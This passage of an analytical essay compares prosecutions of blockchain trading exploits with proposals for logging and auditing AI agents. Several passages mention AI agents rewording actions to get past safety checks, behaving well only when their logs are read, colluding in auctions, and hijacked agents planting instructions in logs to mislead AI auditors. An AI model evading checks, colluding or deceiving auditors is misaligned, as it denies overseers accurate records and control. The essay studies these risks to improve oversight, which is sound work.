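The defence argued that the strategy was legitimate trading, not that someone else had carried it out. In Steptoe's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), the brothers asked the court to dismiss the indictment, but the case went to trial. In November 2025 the jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge declared a mistrial. The brothers then asked for an acquittal, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group for decentralised finance, offered a brief in their support.

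On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the defendants. She concluded that no reasonable jury could have convicted them, even when the trial evidence was read as favourably to the prosecution as possible, because the prosecutors had not proved a material misrepresentation, which wire fraud requires. A misrepresentation is material if it is capable of influencing the person or system that receives it.

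Clarke found that the false entries in the header, the obvious candidate for a fraudulent statement, "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay's software never read them. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as writing that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". The scheme may have frustrated the spirit of MEV-Boost's design, but that did not make it fraud. The money laundering charge failed too, because it depended on the money being the proceeds of fraud.

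One can object that the relay did rely on the validator's signature when it released the block, because a validator normally signs a header only if it means to publish that block. Prosecutors relied on a similar theory, which critics called the "honest validator" theory. It holds that anyone who takes part in the system implicitly promises to behave as its designers expect. Toon reports that Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group, worried that accepting this theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct on Ethereum validators".

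I think the objection to the ruling is reasonable but not decisive. The designers surely did expect validators to be honest in this sense. But if every such expectation were a promise that people could be imprisoned for breaking, validators would have to guess which features of the software were rules and which were only assumptions. A written rule would have avoided this problem, but there wasn't one. The bots in this case were also themselves exploiting the design at ordinary traders' expense.

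The ruling is narrower than some people who celebrated it suggested. Clarke said she was not deciding whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". The decision also does not protect everyone who deliberately gives a program false data. If the relay had read the false entries and released the block because of them, the argument about materiality would have been quite different.

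### Avraham Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Clarke compared the case to Avraham Eisenberg's. In October 2022, Eisenberg took about $110 million from Mango Markets, a trading and lending service on Solana. He took both sides of a large bet on the price of Mango's own token, MNGO, and then bought enough MNGO elsewhere to push up the price. This produced an enormous profit on one side of the bet, which Mango's software accepted as collateral. He borrowed against it with no intention of repaying.

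Nobody had to trace Avraham Eisenberg, because he said publicly that he had been involved in the Mango Markets trades and considered them legal. He returned about $67 million under an agreement with Mango's token holders. In April 2024, a jury convicted him of wire fraud, commodities fraud and commodities manipulation.

A judge overturned all three convictions in May 2025, for two different reasons. On wire fraud, he found insufficient evidence of a false statement. Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case* (2025) explains that Eisenberg had manipulated the price to get the loans but had not told Mango Markets anything materially false. The software checked what his position was worth at current prices, and the figure it got was accurate. This part of the decision resembles Clarke's.

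The court overturned the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong place. Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico, and prosecutors could not show a sufficient connection to Manhattan. Venable points out that they often establish such a connection through the banking system, which these trades did not use. A ledger copied onto thousands of computers records when a trade happened but provides little evidence of where. Because the ruling on these convictions was about location, it did not establish that Eisenberg was allowed to manipulate the price.

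### Wash trading with bots

American prosecutors have had more success against wash trading, in which someone trades with themselves to make a market look busy. Projects that launch a new token want it to look popular, and some firms charge a fee to make it look that way, using bots that trade between wallets the firms control.

In October 2024, federal prosecutors in Massachusetts announced charges against 18 people and companies. The FBI had arranged the creation of its own token, NexFundAI, and undercover agents posed as its promoters. Firms offered to fake its trading volume and described how they would do it. One of them, CLS Global, pleaded guilty in early 2025 and agreed to pay about $428,000. Another, Gotbit, pleaded guilty and forfeited about $23 million, and its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received an eight-month prison sentence.

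The bots' trades were important evidence because they showed that the firms had done what they offered to do. The trades alone would have been weaker evidence, because a legitimate market maker also buys and sells the same token all day, often from several wallets. An outsider who suspects that the wallets share an owner has to rely on the kinds of clues that Heimbach and colleagues used. The firms' own explanations to the undercover agents removed most of the doubt.

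Wash trades are also easier to describe as deception than what Eisenberg or the Peraire-Buenos did. The whole purpose of a wash trade is to make other people believe in demand that doesn't exist, so the trade itself is the false statement, and it can mislead human buyers. Prosecutors treated the tokens as securities, and American securities law has long prohibited this kind of manipulation.

The guilty pleas do not show that a court would have accepted every part of this argument. A company that pleads guilty does not contest at trial whether its token counted as a security, and it may have decided that a fine would be cheaper than a trial.

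### Identity, intent and an applicable rule

| | Peraire-Bueno | Eisenberg | Wash-trading firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Not disputed at trial | Admitted publicly | Known from undercover dealings |
| Evidence of purpose | Alleged months of planning, online searches | Public statements | Offers to fake trading volume |
| Rule | Wire fraud; no market rule | Wire fraud; commodities law, in the wrong court | Wire fraud and securities manipulation |
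| Result | Mistrial, then acquittal | Convictions overturned | Guilty pleas |

Prosecutors were able to bring these cases because they knew who the defendants were. The people behind the seven Ethereum bots and the theft from jaredfromsubway.eth have not appeared in court, although the ledger records their conduct in as much detail as that of the Peraire-Buenos. Identity does not explain why some prosecutions succeeded and others failed, since prosecutors had identified the defendants in all of them.

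Evidence of intent was also plentiful in all three cases, and almost all of it came from outside the ledger. It mattered most for wash trading, where the trades had a possible innocent explanation that could be ruled out using the firms' own words. It was not enough in the brothers' case, because proof that they had carefully planned to exploit the relay did not establish a misrepresentation, which the case lacked.

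The clearest difference between the cases is the law that prosecutors relied on. Public records of the trades helped to produce guilty pleas where the law already prohibited the conduct and prosecutors had chosen a suitable court, but records of the same quality did not help where prosecutors had to stretch a general fraud law to cover software without terms of use. This is a reasonable reading of the judges' explanations, but three cases are too few to prove it, and prosecutors choose which cases to bring.

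Private services could supply some of the missing rules. An order-flow auction such as Blink already decides which searchers to admit, so it can require them to agree in writing not to trade against the orders they see. A searcher who broke that agreement would have made a false promise to an identifiable company. The company would still have to prove which of its searchers had used the order.

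## What the ledger record implies for logs of AI agents

A company that runs AI agents usually knows its customers' names and can write terms of use, and the lack of both hampered the blockchain cases. But its logs are less reliable than a blockchain, where the trade and the record of it are the same thing. An AI agent's log is normally a report written by the agent or its operator, and either can leave things out.

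### Who would keep the records and who would read them

Most proposals for making AI agents visible do not involve the general public. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sets out three measures that recur in later work. An agent identifier would show others that they are dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would check an agent's actions as they happen and block some of them, without anyone having to store them. Activity logs would record inputs and outputs for later investigation. Both the deployer (the company that runs the agent) and the services the agent uses, such as a flight-booking site, would keep these logs. Some readers might get only summary statistics, while a regulator investigating one user could obtain records with names after showing a compelling need.

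*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended the list to include identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company; incident reports that agents could file about each other; and rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions.

Several proposals from 2026 aim to stop people from falsifying logs. *InterSAGE* (2026) keeps the key that signs each entry where the agent's language model cannot reach it, so someone who hijacks the model can't forge earlier entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the entries and publishes only a fingerprint of them.

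*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) makes the most explicit proposal for a public log, a protocol called Sello. The service that receives an agent's request writes the record, so the agent can't falsify it. The service signs a receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and adds it to a public log. Figuera also suggests letting a regulator decrypt the receipts. He acknowledges that no service has yet adopted the protocol.

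AI agents that transact on blockchains come closest to having fully public records. The ERC-8004 registry, which opened on Ethereum in January 2026, lets anyone read an agent's registration and reviews. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May.

| Proposal | What the record contains | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
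| Activity logs (Chan and colleagues, 2024) | Selected inputs and outputs, including tool use | Deployers and services; regulators and others according to need |
| Singapore Consensus | Tool calls, results, reasoning, rejected plans | "Authorised parties"; users, through an interface |
| *InterSAGE* | Signed entries for tool calls, delegated tasks and messages | Anyone to whom the agent proves its history |
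| *Agent Flight Recorder* | Proposed action, safety checks, human approval, what ran, effects, sources consulted, software version, who delegated the task | Auditors to whom the operator gives keys; the public sees fingerprints |
| Sello (Figuera) | Type of action, fingerprints of input and output, result, time | The agent's owner; the public sees which service issued the receipt |
| ERC-8004 (Xiong and colleagues) | Registration details, reviewers' scores | Everyone |

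The proposals disagree about whether to record an agent's reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because the form of reasoning varies between models and it may contain private information or trade secrets. The court cases are a reason to record it, since almost all the evidence of intent came from outside the ledger. But competitors would want to copy the reasoning more than any other part of a log, so fewer people should have access to it than to the record of actions.

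### An action and a report of an action

Every trade on Ethereum creates a ledger entry, because the entry itself moves the tokens, but an AI agent can delete a file without logging it. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not guarantee a complete log. An action that bypasses the software that records tool calls leaves no gap for an auditor to find. Sello has a similar limit, because an agent that avoids participating services produces no receipts. The operator of the public log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and each of the ten would pass every check.

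Even when a log records an action, the entry may be useless to an investigator. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but not what the agent asked for. In another example, an agent sends an email with human approval, but the log omits that a safety check had blocked an earlier version. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent corrected the email or reworded it to get past the check. The paper also proves that if checking a rule requires a field that the log never records, no number of entries will show whether the agent obeyed the rule.

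Registering agents on a blockchain does not solve this, because they do most of their work off the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues found that between 98.7 and 100 percent of ERC-8004 reviews, depending on the blockchain, had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. The ledger proves that an address posted a review, but not that the reviewer ever used the agent.

The evidence from trading bots therefore applies fully only to agent actions that take place on a blockchain, such as payments. The rest of an agent's work is more like the parts of trading that the ledger doesn't record, such as discarded bids and private deals.

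### Names, rules and penalties

Pseudonyms limited what anyone could do about harmful bots, and the same problem arises wherever an AI agent can cheaply acquire a new identity. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment into each address that had reviewed an AI agent and found that many shared a funder. They therefore flagged 59 percent of reviewers on BNB Smart Chain, 74 percent on Ethereum and 91 percent on Base as probable fakes. A shared funder is weak evidence if it is an exchange with many customers, but the largest groups also reused the same scores and labels. Without the flagged reviews, 87 percent of reviewed agents on Base had no rating. The typical review there cost about a quarter of a cent to post. Public data made the manipulation easy to find but did not prevent it, as with sandwich bots.

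Agents that work through a deployer are different because the deployer normally has a customer account and payment details. Chan and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that the customer's name doesn't have to be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action, much as internet providers do. This would fill the ledger's largest gap without exposing every user, but it would miss agents that people run on their own computers.

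Identifying an agent takes more than a name, however. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends linking the operator to the model or software version, the agent's permitted tasks and its past behaviour. The version matters because a clean history is weak evidence of how an agent will behave after its operator replaces the model.

The blockchain evidence about rules is the most applicable to AI agents. Penalties were easiest to apply where the rule was narrow, as with Ethereum's ban on contradictory signatures. An operator can give an AI agent similarly narrow rules, such as "no payment above $1,000 without human approval", and log the fields needed to check them. Nian and colleagues propose software that returns one of three results: the agent complied, it broke the rule, or the log has too little information to tell. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) proposes a standard record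 of such policy decisions for agents that send blockchain transactions. Enforcing a broad rule against exploiting other people would still require judgement, as it does with sandwich attacks.

A deployer can also suspend an agent, which is a stronger penalty than withdrawing some of a validator's stake. But the deployer earns money from the agent and often keeps its log, so the deployer has a reason not to record a violation. An independent party therefore has to check. *Tempting the Agent* explains that outside validation can make misconduct harder, raise the chance of detection or allow financial penalties. ERC-8004 includes a registry for such checks, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains they studied.

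Years of sandwich attacks on public blockchains can't show how AI agents respond to an audience. Developers train agents partly on how people judge their conduct, so Prat's conformity effect could apply to agents even though it hardly applies to trading bots. An agent may also recognise that others will read its log and adjust what it writes. Good behaviour in front of readers would therefore not show that the agent behaves well when no one is reading.

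### Rivals, private information and second chances

Bots on Ethereum compete for the same profits, so almost any visible opportunity is useful to another bot. Much of an AI agent's work is not competitive in this way. If an agent tidies a company's files, for example, no competitor gains by doing it first. The evidence on copying and predation applies to agents that bid, negotiate, trade or look for something only one of them can have.

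However, attackers can exploit any agent, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that leaked activity records would help them choose valuable targets. If attackers knew which websites an agent regularly visits, they could plant malicious instructions there. The theft from jaredfromsubway.eth supports this warning, because the attacker succeeded by putting the bot in a situation where its response was predictable.

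Confidentiality matters far more for AI agents than for trading bots, because an agent log may contain private emails or questions about an illness, while a blockchain trade reveals addresses and amounts. In 2024, Chan and colleagues noted that if agents take over many of a person's activities, information about the agents is almost the same as information about the person. Publishing everything in agent logs would therefore do more harm than the blockchain evidence suggests.

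Encryption only partly protects privacy. Sello's receipts show which service issued them, and receipts for the same access token carry the same reference, so an observer can link those receipts. Several receipts from a fertility clinic would reveal a good deal even if nobody could read their contents.

In one respect, the blockchain evidence understates what late readers of agent logs can do. Algithami contrasts blockchain transactions, which are final, with ordinary web requests, where a mistake does little harm. That contrast is too sharp, because the example is a weather lookup and agents also delete databases and send emails through the web. But a bank can reverse a payment, so an auditor who reads an agent's log a day late may get the money back, while the victim of a sandwich attack has no one to ask for a reversal. The evidence about early readers applies directly, because a rival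 who sees an agent's plan can act on it with or without a blockchain.

### A hypothetical auction for surgical gloves

In a hypothetical case, five hospitals use AI agents to buy surgical gloves. Every Monday, a wholesaler sells one lot to the highest bidder. Bids must be at least $30,000 and arrive by noon, and the wholesaler tells only the winner the result. The agent for one hospital, Northside, is allowed to spend up to $50,000 and bids $45,000.

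Suppose a public log shows every bid immediately. The agent for another hospital, Eastgate, can bid $45,100 a second before noon and take the lot, even though Northside would have paid more. Agents that expect this will all wait until the last second. Over many weeks, they might instead start taking turns winning at about $30,000, the kind of tacit cooperation that theory predicts when bidders can watch each other. The log would help them by immediately showing who had broken the pattern. If it also included Northside's instructions, the wholesaler could raise its minimum to just under $50,000. An auditor could also use the log to notice the turn-taking early and stop a sale before delivery.

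If the log is published four weeks late, Eastgate can no longer outbid Northside by $100, although it can still study Northside's habits. Collusion becomes harder because a hospital that loses its turn must wait four weeks to learn from the log who cheated, and the cheat could win three more lots in that time. The delay may not prevent collusion, though, since Danish concrete firms apparently colluded using prices about three months old. The auditor learns of any collusion too late to stop a delivery but in time to fine a hospital. However, Northside's operator has four weeks to edit the log before anyone else sees it.

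A cryptographic commitment prevents that editing. It lets Northside fix its bid in public without revealing it:

1. Northside's agent writes down the hospital's name, the lot number and the bid, and adds a long random number.
2. It puts all of this through a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, the slightest change gives a different one, and there is no practical way to work back from the fingerprint to the text.
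3. It posts the fingerprint in the public log before noon.
4. After noon, it sends the original text, including the random number, to the wholesaler and the auditor.
5. They compute the fingerprint themselves. If it matches the one in the log, they know that the bid has not changed since before noon.

Without the random number, Eastgate could work out the bid by computing the fingerprints of only 20,001 possibilities, every whole-dollar amount from $30,000 to $50,000, and checking which one matched.

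| | Published at once | Published after four weeks | Commitment, opened after noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival hospitals | Every bid, possibly in time to beat it | Old bids, habits, and who broke an agreement | That Northside made a bid |
| Wholesaler | Every bid before the deadline | Bids for its own lots as they arrive; bids to other wholesalers four weeks later | Bids for its own lots, once the deadline has passed |
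| Auditor | Every bid in time to intervene | Every published bid, without proof that nobody edited it | Every opened bid, with proof that it is unchanged |

The commitment also protects Northside from the wholesaler, which can't raise its minimum in response to the bids or reveal them to a favoured hospital before noon. But an agent could later refuse to open its bid, or post several commitments and open the most convenient one. The auction needs to allow only one commitment per hospital and take a deposit that a bidder loses if it doesn't open its bid. Chan and colleagues discuss escrow and smart contracts as ways to make agents keep their promises, and either could hold the deposit. A commitment also can't show how Northside arrived at its bid, so all five agents' commitments would still be valid if they had agreed on their bids by email.

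Blockchain developers call this method commit-reveal, and Mancino and Sevim list it among the early defences against bots that exploit pending transactions. *Agent Flight Recorder* applies the same principle to whole logs. It fingerprints each entry, combines the fingerprints of, say, 100 entries in pairs until one remains, and posts a fingerprint derived from it on a blockchain. The operator can later give an auditor the key to a single entry and the few fingerprints needed to connect it to the public one. With batches of 100, the estimated cost is $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee network.

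Posting the fingerprint publicly also stops an operator from showing different histories to different auditors. In the system's tests, comparison with the public fingerprints exposed all ten such attempts, while linking the entries to each other exposed none, because each version was consistent with itself. But the operator can still alter entries before posting their fingerprint, so somebody has to watch for late postings.

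If Northside revealed its bids to everyone, rivals could study them as they could a log published after a delay. A commitment fixes a record at a particular time, but someone still has to decide who may read it and when.

### The case for publishing everything at once

Full publication lets people investigate without asking permission. Nobody had to appoint the researchers who counted sandwich attacks or found the suspicious reviews on ERC-8004. Whoever controls access to restricted logs can exclude critics, and may be the company with the most to hide. The search for leaks in Ethereum's private order services shows the danger, because Heimbach and colleagues needed data from a competitor of one of those services. Restricted logs could also become a tool for surveillance, as Chan and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 paper, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a government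 was misusing them. Immediate publication also gives outsiders a chance to stop harm in progress.

Most of these points support publication, even if it is delayed. The studies of sandwich attacks used data that was months or years old. Daian's team had to record bids live only because the network discarded them, so a rule requiring the bids to be kept would have worked just as well. Immediate access can help in an emergency, but at the sBOLD vault the copying bots had finished 17 minutes before the first public alert.

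The objection to gatekeepers is harder to answer. A fixed publication date would limit a gatekeeper's power, as would giving several independent organisations access from the start. Public commitments would prevent the gatekeeper from changing old entries unnoticed. But logs with a lot of personal information should never be published in full, so someone will have to decide who sees them.

### The case for delay and restricted access

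Delaying publication of logs prevents sandwich attacks and the copying of pending trades, the harms for which the blockchain evidence is strongest. Restricting access to them also keeps old records from competitors who would use them to collude or predict an agent's next move, while still letting auditors read everything.

The right delay before publishing a log depends on how long its information stays useful. A bid for this week's gloves may be harmless to reveal in a few months, while a negotiating strategy could be worth copying for years. If a log reveals a software flaw, the delay should last until someone has fixed it, because readers could otherwise exploit it as the Nomad crowd did.

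The apparent leaks from Ethereum's order-flow auctions are the best argument against restricting access to agent logs. A few readers who can trade on what they learn may be worse than many, because they face less competition for the profit. But searchers in those auctions had to see the orders to bid on them, while an auditor doesn't need to trade. Whoever controls an agent log can therefore exclude competitors of the agent's owner and forbid other readers to trade on what they see. The controller should also record who opened which entries, so that investigators can trace a leak.

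Restricted access can also shut out the people an agent has harmed, who have the strongest reason to look. They need only the entries about their own dealings with the agent. A service that issues Sello receipts could keep its own copies, and the Singapore Consensus would give users an interface for inspecting what an agent did on their behalf. Neither would help much when an agent affects someone who never used it or dealt with it directly.

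### AI systems as readers

People cannot read agents' logs as fast as agents produce them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that agents' speed and scale defeat traditional monitoring, and Chan and colleagues expected software to do most real-time monitoring. Better logs make this monitoring easier. In one simulated incident, *Agent Flight Recorder*'s developers searched an ordinary text log for a particular safety check and got 79 results, only one of them correct. A search of their structured log returned only the correct entry. A capable AI reader could probably have found that entry among the 79 results, but it would have needed more computation.

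The same improvements help imitators. Unlike the copying program APE, an AI system that reads a negotiation log could work out why an offer succeeded and use the idea with a different supplier. A log that includes reasoning and rejected plans would also give such a system much more information than the compiled code on a blockchain does.

If everyone receives a log at the same time, AI tools that make logs easier to read will probably help imitators more than auditors. An imitator, like an attacker looking for a flaw in a smart contract, needs to find only one thing that works and can use it without anyone's agreement. An auditor who finds a possible violation still has to rule out innocent explanations and persuade someone with authority to act. Giving auditors the logs first would let them benefit from AI tools before imitators do.

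AI auditors also have a weakness that conventional software lacks. A dishonest agent, or someone who has hijacked an agent, could write log entries containing instructions meant to mislead the auditor. Figuera suggests comparing an agent's own account with receipts from the services it used, which would help because the agent doesn't write the receipts. A mismatch could mean that either the agent or the service lied, and a person would have to find out which.
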